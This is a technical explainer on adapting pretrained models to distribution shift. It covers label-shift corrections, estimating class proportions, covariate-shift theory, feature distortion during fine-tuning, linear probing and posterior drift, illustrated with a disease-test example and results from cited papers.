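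The proportions of K classes sum to one, so only K − 1 numbers are unknown. For ten classes, nine numbers are unknown, whereas a new head on a representation with 2,048 features has 20,490 parameters.

Suppose a hospital diagnoses 50 outbreak patients to estimate the new prevalence. If the true prevalence is 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. An estimate within two standard errors of the truth gives a corrected probability of disease after a positive test of roughly 61% to 84%. This range is wide, but both ends are much closer to the true 75% than the uncorrected 33% is. With 500 patients, the range narrows to 71–78%.

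The hospital could instead use the 50 diagnoses to choose the constant that makes the model's average prediction for these patients equal to the fraction who are ill. Fitting a logistic regression with only an intercept does this. In the outbreak, counting and fitting both approach log 6 as the sample grows. At the specialist clinic, where selection by test result raised prevalence to 17%, the two methods give different constants. A correction based on the count would raise the probability for a positive test from 33%, which is correct there, to 47%. The fitted constant would be about zero, because the model's average prediction at the clinic is already 17%. Fitting is therefore safer when it is unclear whether the change is label shift.

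### A test on real text

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, compared the two approaches on language data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to recognise five emotions, with a separate classifier for each of three datasets of Reddit comments, film subtitles and other social media posts. They then applied each classifier to the other two datasets. Annotators had marked each emotion at very different rates across the datasets. In a separate comparison with one shared network, a head trained on the social media posts labelled 71% of 2,765 test posts as fearful, while a head trained on the Reddit comments labelled 8%. Yet the two heads ranked the posts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

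The table shows the error that remained after different corrections, averaged over 30 combinations of dataset pair and emotion. Error here is the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) minus the Brier score of a classifier trained on the target dataset and given the corresponding correction.

| Correction | Target labels used | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
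| None | None | 0.112 |
| Constant calculated from class proportions | Overall proportions only | 0.055 |
| Constant fitted to labelled examples | Labelled examples | 0.031 |
| Flexible curve that preserves the ranking | Labelled examples | 0.023 |

Fitting one constant per emotion removed 72% of the excess error, and a far more flexible correction removed only a little more. For film subtitles, about 50 randomly chosen labelled examples worked nearly as well as the full set of 2,810. The Reddit comments required larger random samples because many emotions are rare there, so a small sample often contained no positive example. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure that each sample contained both positive and negative examples, 25 examples were nearly enough.

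These datasets differ in their texts, annotation schemes and proportions, so this isn't pure label shift. The constants still helped, but a constant cannot change the order in which a classifier ranks texts by one emotion, and the transferred classifiers had lost 55% of the target classifiers' ability to separate positive from negative texts. For classifiers moved from film subtitles to social media posts, the fitted constants left 0.081 of the 0.191 excess, and more labels made little difference there.

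### Estimating the proportions without labels

The new proportions can sometimes come from unlabelled inputs alone. Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation. Under label shift, a fixed model makes the same errors at the same rates within each class as it did on the source. The disease test is positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, so if a fraction π of the population is ill, the fraction that tests positive is

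0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

In the outbreak, 48% test positive, so the hospital can calculate that π = (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 40% without diagnosing anyone.

For more classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source example belongs to class j and the model predicts class i. If q lists how often the model predicts each class on the target, then q = Cw, so w = C⁻¹q. This works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C has an inverse.

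Inverting the matrix also magnifies sampling error. In the disease test, the calculation divides by 0.70, so 50 unlabelled patients give a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 diagnosed patients. The method is still worthwhile if unlabelled patients are plentiful. But if the test were positive for 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy people, the calculation would divide by 0.10 and the standard error would be 71 points. Small samples can even produce impossible estimates. If only 15% of a sample tested positive, the estimated prevalence would be −7%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

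With many classes, the smallest singular value of C, written σ, takes the place of the 0.70. Their bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

for k classes, n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the proportion of the rarest source class. If that class makes up 1% of the source, the factor 1/σ² is 100 times as large as it would be at 10%. The bound is too cautious to use for planning, though. For ten equally common classes and a perfect classifier, it applies only when there are more than about 91,000 source examples.

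Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that with few examples the estimated matrix may be nearly non-invertible, and the weights can then be "arbitrarily bad". Their method estimates how far each weight is from 1, the value that means no correction, with a penalty on large differences, and applies only a fraction λ of the estimated change. They give a simple rule, which ignores logarithmic factors, for choosing between full correction and none. For ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier, 10,000 source examples and a shift of size 1 (the length of the vector w − 1), correction is worthwhile under this rule once there are about 120 unlabelled target examples. A shift half as large needs about 490, because a smaller shift is harder to distinguish from noise and does less harm if left uncorrected.

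Another method, expectation–maximisation (EM), needs no confusion matrix. Saerens and colleagues applied it to this problem in 2002. It averages the model's predictions on the target to estimate the class proportions, corrects the predictions with this estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In the outbreak, the estimated prevalence would rise from 10% to 17%, then 24%, then 30%, and eventually reach 40%.

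EM depends on good source probabilities, which real models often lack. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studied models that choose among options supplied by the user, and simulated label shift by resampling test sets. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev, a commercial model of this kind, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.271 under moderate shift. EM alone lowered the gap only to 0.254, but recalibrating the model on labelled examples from before the shift and then applying EM lowered it to 0.071. Most of this gain came from fixing errors that existed before the proportions changed. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) also warns that constants alone are not enough when a model is miscalibrated even without label shift.

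On the emotion datasets, where the texts changed too, EM slightly worsened the excess Brier score, from 0.112 to 0.122. Even a few dozen labels are worth having, because estimates from unlabelled data can be wrong when the change is not label shift. For example, black-box estimation would infer a prevalence of 40% at the specialist clinic, where the true figure is 17%.

### Do the features survive?

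All these corrections assume that the representation still separates the classes. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from long-tailed recognition, where a few classes supply most of the training images and many classes have only a handful. Training a model on such data and testing it on equal numbers of images from every class creates a large label shift.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used three image collections of this kind, including a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of between 5 and 1,280 images each. They trained networks with several sampling schemes, then froze the representation and adjusted only the head. Ordinary sampling, in which the common classes dominate, produced the best representations. Showing the network every class equally often throughout training, a standard remedy for imbalance,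 produced worse ones.

Two simple ways of adjusting the head worked well. In one, Kang and colleagues gave the network a new head and trained it for ten epochs with every class appearing equally often. In the other, they did no further training. They had noticed that common classes end up with longer weight vectors in the head, so they divided each vector by a power of its length. Adjusting the head was enough to outperform more complicated losses and sampling schemes designed for long-tailed data. This suggests that imbalance mainly distorts the head, although most of these networks learned from scratch on the imbalanced data. (The exception was a network for recognising places, which started from ImageNet pretraining.)

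The change in proportions is more extreme when the fine-tuning data lack some of the classes used in pretraining. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues studied this case in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on sketches of half its classes. Accuracy on sketches of those classes rose by roughly 60 points, but accuracy on the other half fell from 23% to 3%.

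The fine-tuned model lost accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data because their logits had become too low relative to those of the other classes. Mai and colleagues tested the features without the head by assigning each image to the class whose average features were nearest, and found that fine-tuning had improved the features even for the absent classes. The fine-tuned head could also still tell the absent classes apart from one another. Adding a single constant to all the absent classes' logits restored most of the lost accuracy and often gave better overall results than a specialised training method.

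Bayes' rule helps explain this result. The absent classes make up none of the fine-tuning data, so a model that learned those data perfectly would never predict them, and the exact correction to their logits would be infinite. After limited training, their logits are too low but still finite, so adding a finite constant is enough. The size of that constant can't be calculated from class proportions and has to be chosen some other way. The correction still worked when the fine-tuning classes were animals and the absent ones vehicles. It was less reliable with Adam, a common optimiser, which damaged the model noticeably unless the learning rate and weight decay were small.

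*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracks this process in CLIP epoch by epoch. On classes missing from the fine-tuning data, calibration first improved, then worsened as the logits drifted further from their pretrained values. Accuracy on those classes changed only gradually during this time, but it also fell in the last epochs. The output probabilities therefore seem to become miscalibrated well before the model loses the ability to recognise a class, though long fine-tuning can harm both.

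Full fine-tuning on imbalanced data can also damage the rare classes that are present. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that it lowered accuracy on rare classes, while lightweight fine-tuning, which changes far fewer weights, worked better. The paper attributes the damage to inconsistent class conditions, meaning that the distribution of features within a class differs between training and test images. A flexible network may, for example, pull the features of its five training images of a rare bird close together, but not the features of new images of that bird. P(x|y) would then be stable for the images but not for their features, and no constant added to the logits could fix that. This may also help explain why absent classes fared better in the sketch experiment, since a network cannot overfit images it never receives.

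### Rare and missing classes

Fifty patients were enough in the outbreak because about 20 of them were ill. For a rare class, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of examples from that class, however large the whole sample is. With four such examples, an estimate that is off by one standard error misstates the odds by a factor of about 1.6.

Often there will be no examples at all. If a class makes up 1% of the target, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing it. Taking the observed proportion literally would set the probability of that class to zero for every future input, although a count of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true proportion of up to about 6%. It is better to combine the count with an earlier estimate. Patel and Yin (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics under Sparse Positive Labels*, do this to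 estimate how often each bird species calls at a given site, month and hour:

(n⁺ + αp) / (n + α)

Here n is the number of recordings from that place and time, n⁺ is the number that contain the species, p is the species' overall frequency, and α sets how strongly the estimate is pulled towards p. The estimate stays near p when there are few recordings and approaches the observed frequency as the number grows. The same formula can estimate class proportions from a small target sample, with the source proportion as p.

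Their results show how informative such frequencies can be. Without any audio, the frequencies for each site, month and hour reached an average precision of 0.462. This metric measures how well the predictions rank the recordings, averaged over species. Using the same overall frequency everywhere gave 0.127, and the best pretrained audio features alone gave 0.491. The frequencies would probably be less useful at a new site, because different recordings from one site could appear in both the training and the validation data. Of the 234 target classes, 159 had no positive example in the labelled recordings, so nobody could measure how well the models recognised them. These classes could still have been present at the site, since annotators had not marked every species in every recording.

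A class with no target examples is a bigger problem for a new head than for a pretrained one. If the pretrained head includes the class, the practitioner can keep that output and give the class a small proportion, but a new head has no examples from which to learn it. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 100 customer requests from a dataset with 150 request types, which left 50 types without an example. The fine-tuned model scored 76 points below Jev, which needed no training examples, on a measure that weights every type equally. When source and target have no classes in common, as in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (Goyal and Edwards, 2025), every class needs target examples.

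### When the classes also look different

Pure label shift is probably rare outside simulations. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus. To study such mixtures, it takes 14 datasets in which P(x|y) already differs between source and target, as it does between photographs and drawings of the same objects, and also varies the class proportions. This gave 560 source–target pairs, which were used to test 13 methods that adapt a model using unlabelled target data.

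Many of these methods improved on an unadapted model when the class proportions stayed the same, but often did worse than no adaptation when the proportions changed severely. Methods that make source and target features look alike overall can do worse because they align examples from different classes. If 10% of source patients and 40% of target patients are ill, the two sets of features can match only if some ill target patients look like healthy source patients.

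Garg and colleagues added two steps to the existing methods. They rebalanced the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data, and then reweighted the final outputs by the estimated target proportions. This often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts in the proportions, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions had not shifted. The correction from Bayes' rule therefore remains useful when P(x|y) changes moderately, as long as another method handles the change in appearance. However, these methods had no target labels, so the benchmark does not measure how much a few dozen would have helped.

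### Unknown proportions in pretraining

The correction also requires the source proportions, and for many pretrained models nobody outside the developer knows them. CLIP learned from captioned images from the web, where some objects appear far more often than others. In *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) ordered the ImageNet classes by their estimated frequency in CLIP's pretraining data and split them into three equal groups. Without fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy was 78.0% on the most common group and 57.2% on the rarest.

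They estimate the hidden proportions from labelled target examples. One of their methods searches for the proportions whose removal gives the lowest error. The other first averages the model's predicted probabilities over the examples of each class. In the disease test, a model that has learned the source perfectly gives ill people an average probability of illness of 30.1% and healthy people an average of 7.8%. If a fraction q of the source was ill, the overall average on the source must also have been q:

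q = 0.301q + 0.078(1 − q)

The solution is 10%, the true source prevalence, and the calculation uses no source data. The solution is the same whatever the target prevalence, as long as there are some examples of each class. With many classes, the same condition makes the source proportions an eigenvector of a matrix of average predictions.

Zhu and colleagues then subtract the logarithm of the estimated proportions from CLIP's logits, correct a fine-tuned version of CLIP in the same way, and add the two sets of logits. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.9 to 4.4 points on average across 11 datasets with few examples per class. Part of the gain comes from combining two models. But on the rarest ImageNet classes, an existing method that combines them without the correction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the corrected combination raised it by 1.5 points.

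These gains are small compared with the 21-point gap between common and rare classes. The estimate assumes that each class looks the same on the web as in the target, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Rare classes may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than the change in proportions, for example because CLIP had fewer images to learn their features from.

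## How well does pretraining carry over when only the inputs change?

Covariate shift does not change the correct prediction for any input, but a model trained on finite data tends to make its largest errors on inputs that were rare in the source data. How well pretraining carries over therefore depends largely on how common those inputs are in the target data.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analyse the most favourable case. They assume that the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true P(y|x), and that the source data contain information about every parameter. Fitting the model to n source examples by ordinary maximum likelihood, without any target data, then gives an excess error on the target of order

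Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

No other method using the same data can improve on this by more than a constant factor. I_S is the Fisher information matrix of the source and describes how precisely source examples determine the parameters. I_T is the same matrix for the target and describes how much errors in the parameters affect the target loss. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, these matrices are the averages of xxᵀ over the source and target inputs, so they depend on the inputs' means as well as their variances.

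For example, suppose a linear model has 100 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source. In the target, the variances are the same but the mean has moved by a distance δ. The trace is then 100 + δ². A move of 5 raises it to 125, so the model needs 25% more source examples than it would without a shift. A move of 30 raises it to 1,000, so the model needs ten times as many. At that distance the two sets of inputs hardly overlap, and the fit carries over only because the true relation is linear. The guarantee also requires a much larger sample, on the order of a million examples.

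### What breaks the favourable case

If the model is misspecified, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose the true outcome is x² and the model is a straight line. If source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2. If target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line has a slope of 3. The source line's mean squared error on the target is 16 times that of the best target line. More source data would not reduce this error, even though the source covers every target input.

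The usual correction is to weight each source example by P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio of the target density to the source density. In this example, the weights are zero for all source inputs below 1, so the weighted fit recovers the slope of 3. Ge and colleagues prove that weighting can succeed where ordinary maximum likelihood fails when the model is misspecified, but their guarantee requires the ratio to be bounded. If the model is well-specified, weighting only makes the estimate noisier.

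Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately well-specified. This is plausible for a whole network but less so for a linear probe, which can use only the features that pretraining produced. However, a flexible model needs source data wherever the target has inputs. Where the source has none, the density ratio is infinite, which Feng and Tian (2024) call "not fixable in general" in *Lecture 3* of a course on transfer learning. Only labelled target examples or an assumption about the shape of P(y|x), such as linearity, can then help.

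### A direction with little source data

To illustrate thin coverage, suppose a linear model predicts blood pressure from weight and age, which are uncorrelated and measured as differences from their averages. In the target, a general hospital, both have a variance of 1. In the source, an army clinic, weight also has a variance of 1, but age has a variance of only 0.01 because nearly all patients are young. The noise variance is 1 in both places.

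With M source examples, the expected squared error on the target, beyond the noise, is about

(1/1 + 1/0.01) / M = 101/M

Almost all of it comes from age. With 1,000 source examples the error is 0.101, which is worse than the 0.04 achieved by training from scratch on 50 hospital patients.

Using both sets of data works much better. In the best possible combination, the coefficient for weight draws on 1,050 examples. For age, the 1,000 source examples are worth only 10 target examples, so together with the 50 hospital patients they are worth 60. The error falls to 1/1,050 + 1/60, or about 0.018. Reaching this error would take about 5,700 examples from the source alone or 114 from the target alone. The 50 hospital patients therefore save about 4,700 source examples. (Fine-tuning only approximates this combination, because it starts from the pretrained weights and no longer has the source data.)

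If all the source patients were the same age, the hospital could not learn the effect of age from them, however many there were. It would have to learn that effect entirely from its own patients.

### How much source data replaces target data

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, extend this reasoning to any number of inputs, including more inputs than examples. Their model trains by stochastic gradient descent on M source examples, one at a time, and then on N target examples. In the simplest version of the theory, the source and target covariance matrices have the same principal directions, and direction i has variance μᵢ in the source and λᵢ in the target.

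For a model trained only on the source, each direction adds to the error in one of two ways:

- If μᵢ is above about 1/(γM), where γ is the initial step size, the model learns the direction. Noise in the source labels then adds an error proportional to λᵢ/(μᵢM), as in the blood pressure example.
- If μᵢ is below this threshold, gradient descent barely changes the weight from its starting value of zero. Label noise adds little, but the model misses most of the direction's true effect wᵢ, which adds an error of about λᵢwᵢ².

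Here M is the number of source examples divided by its logarithm, because the step size shrinks during training. In the blood pressure example, a step size of 0.04 and 1,000 source examples give a threshold of about 0.17. The variance of age, 0.01, is far below that threshold, so gradient descent would learn little about age.

Wu and colleagues then ask how many source examples do the work of N target examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sufficient number is

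M ≈ N² r / D

where r is the largest ratio λᵢ/μᵢ among the directions that N target examples could teach the model, and D is the effective number of directions in the target. If N is 100, D is 10 and r is 1, about 1,000 source examples are enough. If one important direction has a hundred times less variance in the source than in the target, r is 100 and the number rises to 100,000. When the important target directions also have high variance in the source, r stays small. The covariance matrices are then well aligned, and at most about N² source examples are needed.

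The square comes from a worst case over all the ways the source could distribute its remaining variance, so far less source data is enough for many problems. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, one source example is as useful as one target example. The result also assumes that the noise is not small compared with the signal, and that the same weights are best for both distributions.

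Fine-tuning makes the alignment condition easier to meet. A few target examples are enough to learn the directions in which the target varies most, so these drop out of the calculation of r. The source then only has to cover the directions of intermediate target variance, which become fewer as the number of fine-tuning examples grows.

In an example by Wu and colleagues, pretraining followed by fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training on the source or target alone. The target inputs have one strong direction, with variance 1, and about 2/√ε weaker ones. In the source, the strong direction has variance of only ε². The outcome depends on the strong direction and on one of the weak ones, which has variance 1 in the source. To bring the error below ε, training on the target alone takes on the order of ε^(−1.5) examples, because every weak direction adds noise. Training on the source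 alone takes on the order of ε^(−2), because the source varies so little in the strong direction. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning takes only about 1/ε examples from each, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Because of those logarithms, pretraining greatly reduces the number of target examples needed, compared with training from scratch, only when ε is much smaller than 0.0001. At ε = 0.0001, the formulas give 1 million target examples without pretraining and about 850,000 with it. Both are far fewer than the 100 million examples needed with source data alone.

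Simulations with 200 inputs show the effect of alignment more directly. Wu and colleagues kept the source variances fixed and reversed the order of the largest k, so that the target's strongest directions became the source's weaker ones. With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on target data. With k = 10, it did much worse, but a little fine-tuning made up the difference. With k = 20, the target's strongest direction had a source variance of only 1/400, and a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples needed nearly as much target data as one trained from scratch.

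### Shifts that make prediction easier

Covariate shift can also reduce the error. In the blood pressure example, a target in which everyone is young would be easier than the source, because errors in the coefficient for age would hardly matter. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens in linear models with more inputs than training examples. In these models, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, including the noise, and minimum-norm interpolation chooses the smallest weights that do.

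Such a model can still predict well if a few high-variance directions carry the signal and a great many low-variance directions absorb the noise. With k signal directions, n training examples and an effective number R of low-variance directions, the error due to noise is roughly

k/n + n/R

on new source inputs. If the target multiplies the variance of the signal directions by α and that of the others by β, it becomes

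αk/n + βn/R

A shift that lowers both variances reduces the error, and one that raises both increases it. If one rises and the other falls, the result depends on R. For example, with k = 10, n = 100, α = 2 and β = 0.1, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.22 when R = 500. When R = 10,000, the same shift raises the error from 0.11 to 0.20, because the low-variance directions contributed little to the error before the shift.

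Experiments on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 tested this by fitting linear models to ordinary photographs and testing them on altered ones. Blurring, which lowers the variance by removing fine detail, improved accuracy. Adding random noise, which raises the variance of the weak directions, reduced accuracy. Applying both to the same images lowered the signal variance and raised the variance of the remaining directions. Consistent with the theory, this helped when the effective number of low-variance directions was very large and hurt when it was smaller.

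The benefit from blurring did not extend to standard image networks. When Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 until they fitted the training data, both blur and noise made the networks less accurate, noise more so. The linear pattern appeared only in networks whose inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. A linear probe on 2,048 features with 100 examples meets that condition, so the theory may be more relevant to probes than to full fine-tuning. However, these experiments did not use pretrained features.

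### How fine-tuning distorts features

So far the features have been fixed. Full fine-tuning changes them, which can make a model worse on inputs unlike its fine-tuning examples. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature distortion. It shows up when the inputs shift after fine-tuning, for instance when a model fine-tuned on sketches has to classify photographs.

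Consider a network with two inputs, one feature and a head with a single weight:

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the true outcome is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is zero. Linear probing keeps the feature, learns the correct head, v = 1, and predicts correctly for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning starts from a random v and changes v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1. Because x₂ is always zero, b₂ stays at 1. Gradient descent with small steps also keeps v² − b₁² constant, which determines where training ends:

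| Starting value of v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction per unit of x₁ | Prediction per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from linear probing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

All four networks fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. But the correct prediction per unit of x₂ is 1, and the prediction in the last row has the wrong sign. The random head caused the error by forcing b₁ to change while b₂ stayed the same.

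Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks when the fine-tuning examples don't span all input directions. If the pretrained features are close to ideal, the error of full fine-tuning on new inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The bound grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than probing on inputs like the fine-tuning examples, because it can adjust the features to fit those examples.

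They then compared the methods on ten shifts between image datasets, using networks pretrained without class labels. The table shows six of the shifts and the averages.

| Fine-tuning data → test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, another photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
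| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Animals → new subtypes of each class | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Objects → new subtypes of each class | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average without a shift after fine-tuning | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

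Full fine-tuning usually did better than probing when the inputs did not shift and worse when they did. The exceptions among the shifted datasets were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to resemble the fine-tuning data closely. On the sketches, probing did better even without a shift (89.4% against 84.5%), so distortion on new inputs may not fully explain its large lead on the shifted inputs.

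Direct measurements only partly support the explanation. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of images similar to the fine-tuning examples about 13% further than the features of images of new subtypes. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is small. Full fine-tuning was still less accurate than probing (61.3% against 67.1%) even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the shifted test data, which is impossible in practice.

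The fine-tuning sets in these experiments had between 20,000 and over a million images, so a shortage of data was not the main reason probing did better. With a few dozen examples, distortion could affect even inputs from the fine-tuning distribution, because such a small sample leaves many directions uncovered. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which probing could do better with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

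### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The proposed remedy is to train the head with the representation frozen, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the two-input example, the second stage starts with v = 1, which already fits the data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but probing alone would also be enough in that case. The evidence for imperfect features is experimental. On the animal dataset, the two-stage method moved the features about a seventeenth as far as full fine-tuning did.

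*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found a further reason why the method works. The head's weights grew considerably during probing, which reduced the later changes to the features. Large head weights can also make the model badly calibrated, but temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, corrects this.

Newer theory is less favourable. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. This is a conditional shift, because the outcome now depends on a new feature. During probing, the head adjusts the weights of the old features to compensate for the missing one. Those weights have to change again as the network learns the new feature, and the old features change with them.

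In a simulation with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, probing followed by fine-tuning did well at first but then got worse. By the end it had distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning. Two alternatives preserved the old features and predicted much better, though they took longer to train. One used a much lower learning rate for the features than for the head, and the other penalised changes from the features' pretrained values. Since the two-stage method did well early on, stopping the fine-tuning early may avoid much of the harm.

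*Proxy-FDA* (2025) still lists probing, alone or before fine-tuning, among the common remedies for lost robustness. Developers can also average the original and fine-tuned models. With CLIP, they can avoid a randomly initialized head by writing the class names as captions and continuing to train with the original objective, which matches images to text. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) instead limits how the features change. On shifted versions of ImageNet, its method matched the best existing methods while tuning only CLIP's image encoder and a linear head.

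### When frozen features are not enough

Preserving the pretrained features helps only if they suit the target. In *FACT*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on small sets of labelled images chosen to represent a larger collection. With about 62 images from an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer reached 84.4% accuracy with linear probing and 67.3% with full fine-tuning. With about 330 images of aircraft, where the task is to tell similar models apart, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 14.4% against 9.4% for probing. With 2,000 aircraft images, the gap widened, with full fine-tuning at 47.3% and probing at 33.2%.

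Probing followed by fine-tuning roughly matched the better method in all three cases (84.4%, 14.7% and 47.9%). On a similar task with cars, it scored three points lower than full fine-tuning at the largest sample size. The test images came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning images, so these results concern the shift between pretraining and target data. Most of Kumar and colleagues' tests add a second shift, between the fine-tuning and test data.

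Specialised images give similar results. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing had the lowest validation AUC of all the strategies, at 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests models on satellite images of infrastructure, full fine-tuning scored higher than probing but lost more when the training data shrank to 30%. One fine-tuned model, OlmoEarth, fell from 0.540 to 0.444 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a probe on another model, DINOv3, fell from 0.376 to 0.346.

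Sometimes the useful features are in an earlier layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fits probes throughout pretrained vision transformers and attributes the final layers' poor performance to the difference between pretraining and target data. Features from the middle layers were more robust. So a weak result from the usual last-layer probe doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacks useful features for the target data.

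Some methods allow only a limited change to the representation, a middle option between freezing it and changing all of it. LoRA, for example, keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), it did better than full fine-tuning on five of six models. The rank of the correction hardly mattered. For one model, Swin, accuracy stayed between 80.0% and 81.3% as the rank rose from 1 to 16.

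In *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) alternate between training the head and tuning only the normalisation layers. They argue that success depends less on the size of the shift than on how well the fine-tuning sample represents the target. A small sample can make the target look closer to the source or further from it than it is, so they compensate by multiplying the learned scale parameters by a constant. In simulations, the best constant improved accuracy in 1,326 of 1,815 cases, by 2.4 points on average. Since they picked the constant that gave the highest accuracy, a practitioner with few labels should expect a smaller gain.

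With enough representative examples, fine-tuning can correct for even a severe change in the inputs. *LAION-C* (2025) distorts images in ways meant to be unfamiliar to models pretrained on billions of web images. A large vision transformer performed poorly on them at first but became highly accurate after fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs with the same distortions, so the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. However, that experiment used far more than a few hundred examples, and the fine-tuned model may have relied on cues specific to those distortions.

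## What happens when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes?

A conditional shift makes some source labels wrong for the target, so more source data only gives a more precise estimate of the old relation. In the disease test example, a health authority widens the definition of the illness, which raises the share of people with a positive test who count as ill from 33% to 75%. Records from a million more source patients would still give an estimate of 33%, while fifty patients who test positive and are diagnosed under the new definition would give about 75%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

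Fifty labels are enough because only one probability has changed, but they have to come from people who test positive. A random sample would need about 185 patients to include 50 of them. If the new definition had changed the risk differently for every combination of age, symptoms and test result, the hospital would need labels covering all those combinations. The number of target labels needed therefore depends mainly on how complicated the difference between the old and new relations is. The new relation can be very complicated, as long as most of it already held in the source.

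### How the difference determines the number of labels

Statisticians call this problem posterior drift. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume that P(x) is the same in source and target while P(y|x) may differ, and work out how much the source examples can contribute to classification in the target. Their classifier takes a weighted vote among the nearest examples from both datasets. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, consider the case where both distributions are smooth and find that the form of the best achievable error rate depends on which is smoother.

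For a numerical outcome, write f_S(x) for the average outcome at input x in the source and f_T(x) for the average in the target. Then

f_T(x) = f_S(x) + r(x)

where r is the difference. Source data can teach a model f_S, but only target data can teach it r.

Suppose a linear model has 100 independent inputs with variance 1, noise with variance 1, and enough source data to determine the source coefficients exactly. In the target, three coefficients differ from their source values by 0.5 each. The source model's squared error on the target, beyond the noise, is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Refitting only those three coefficients on 50 target examples lowers it to about 3/50, or 0.06. Fitting all 100 coefficients from scratch would take about 1,700 target examples to reach the same error.

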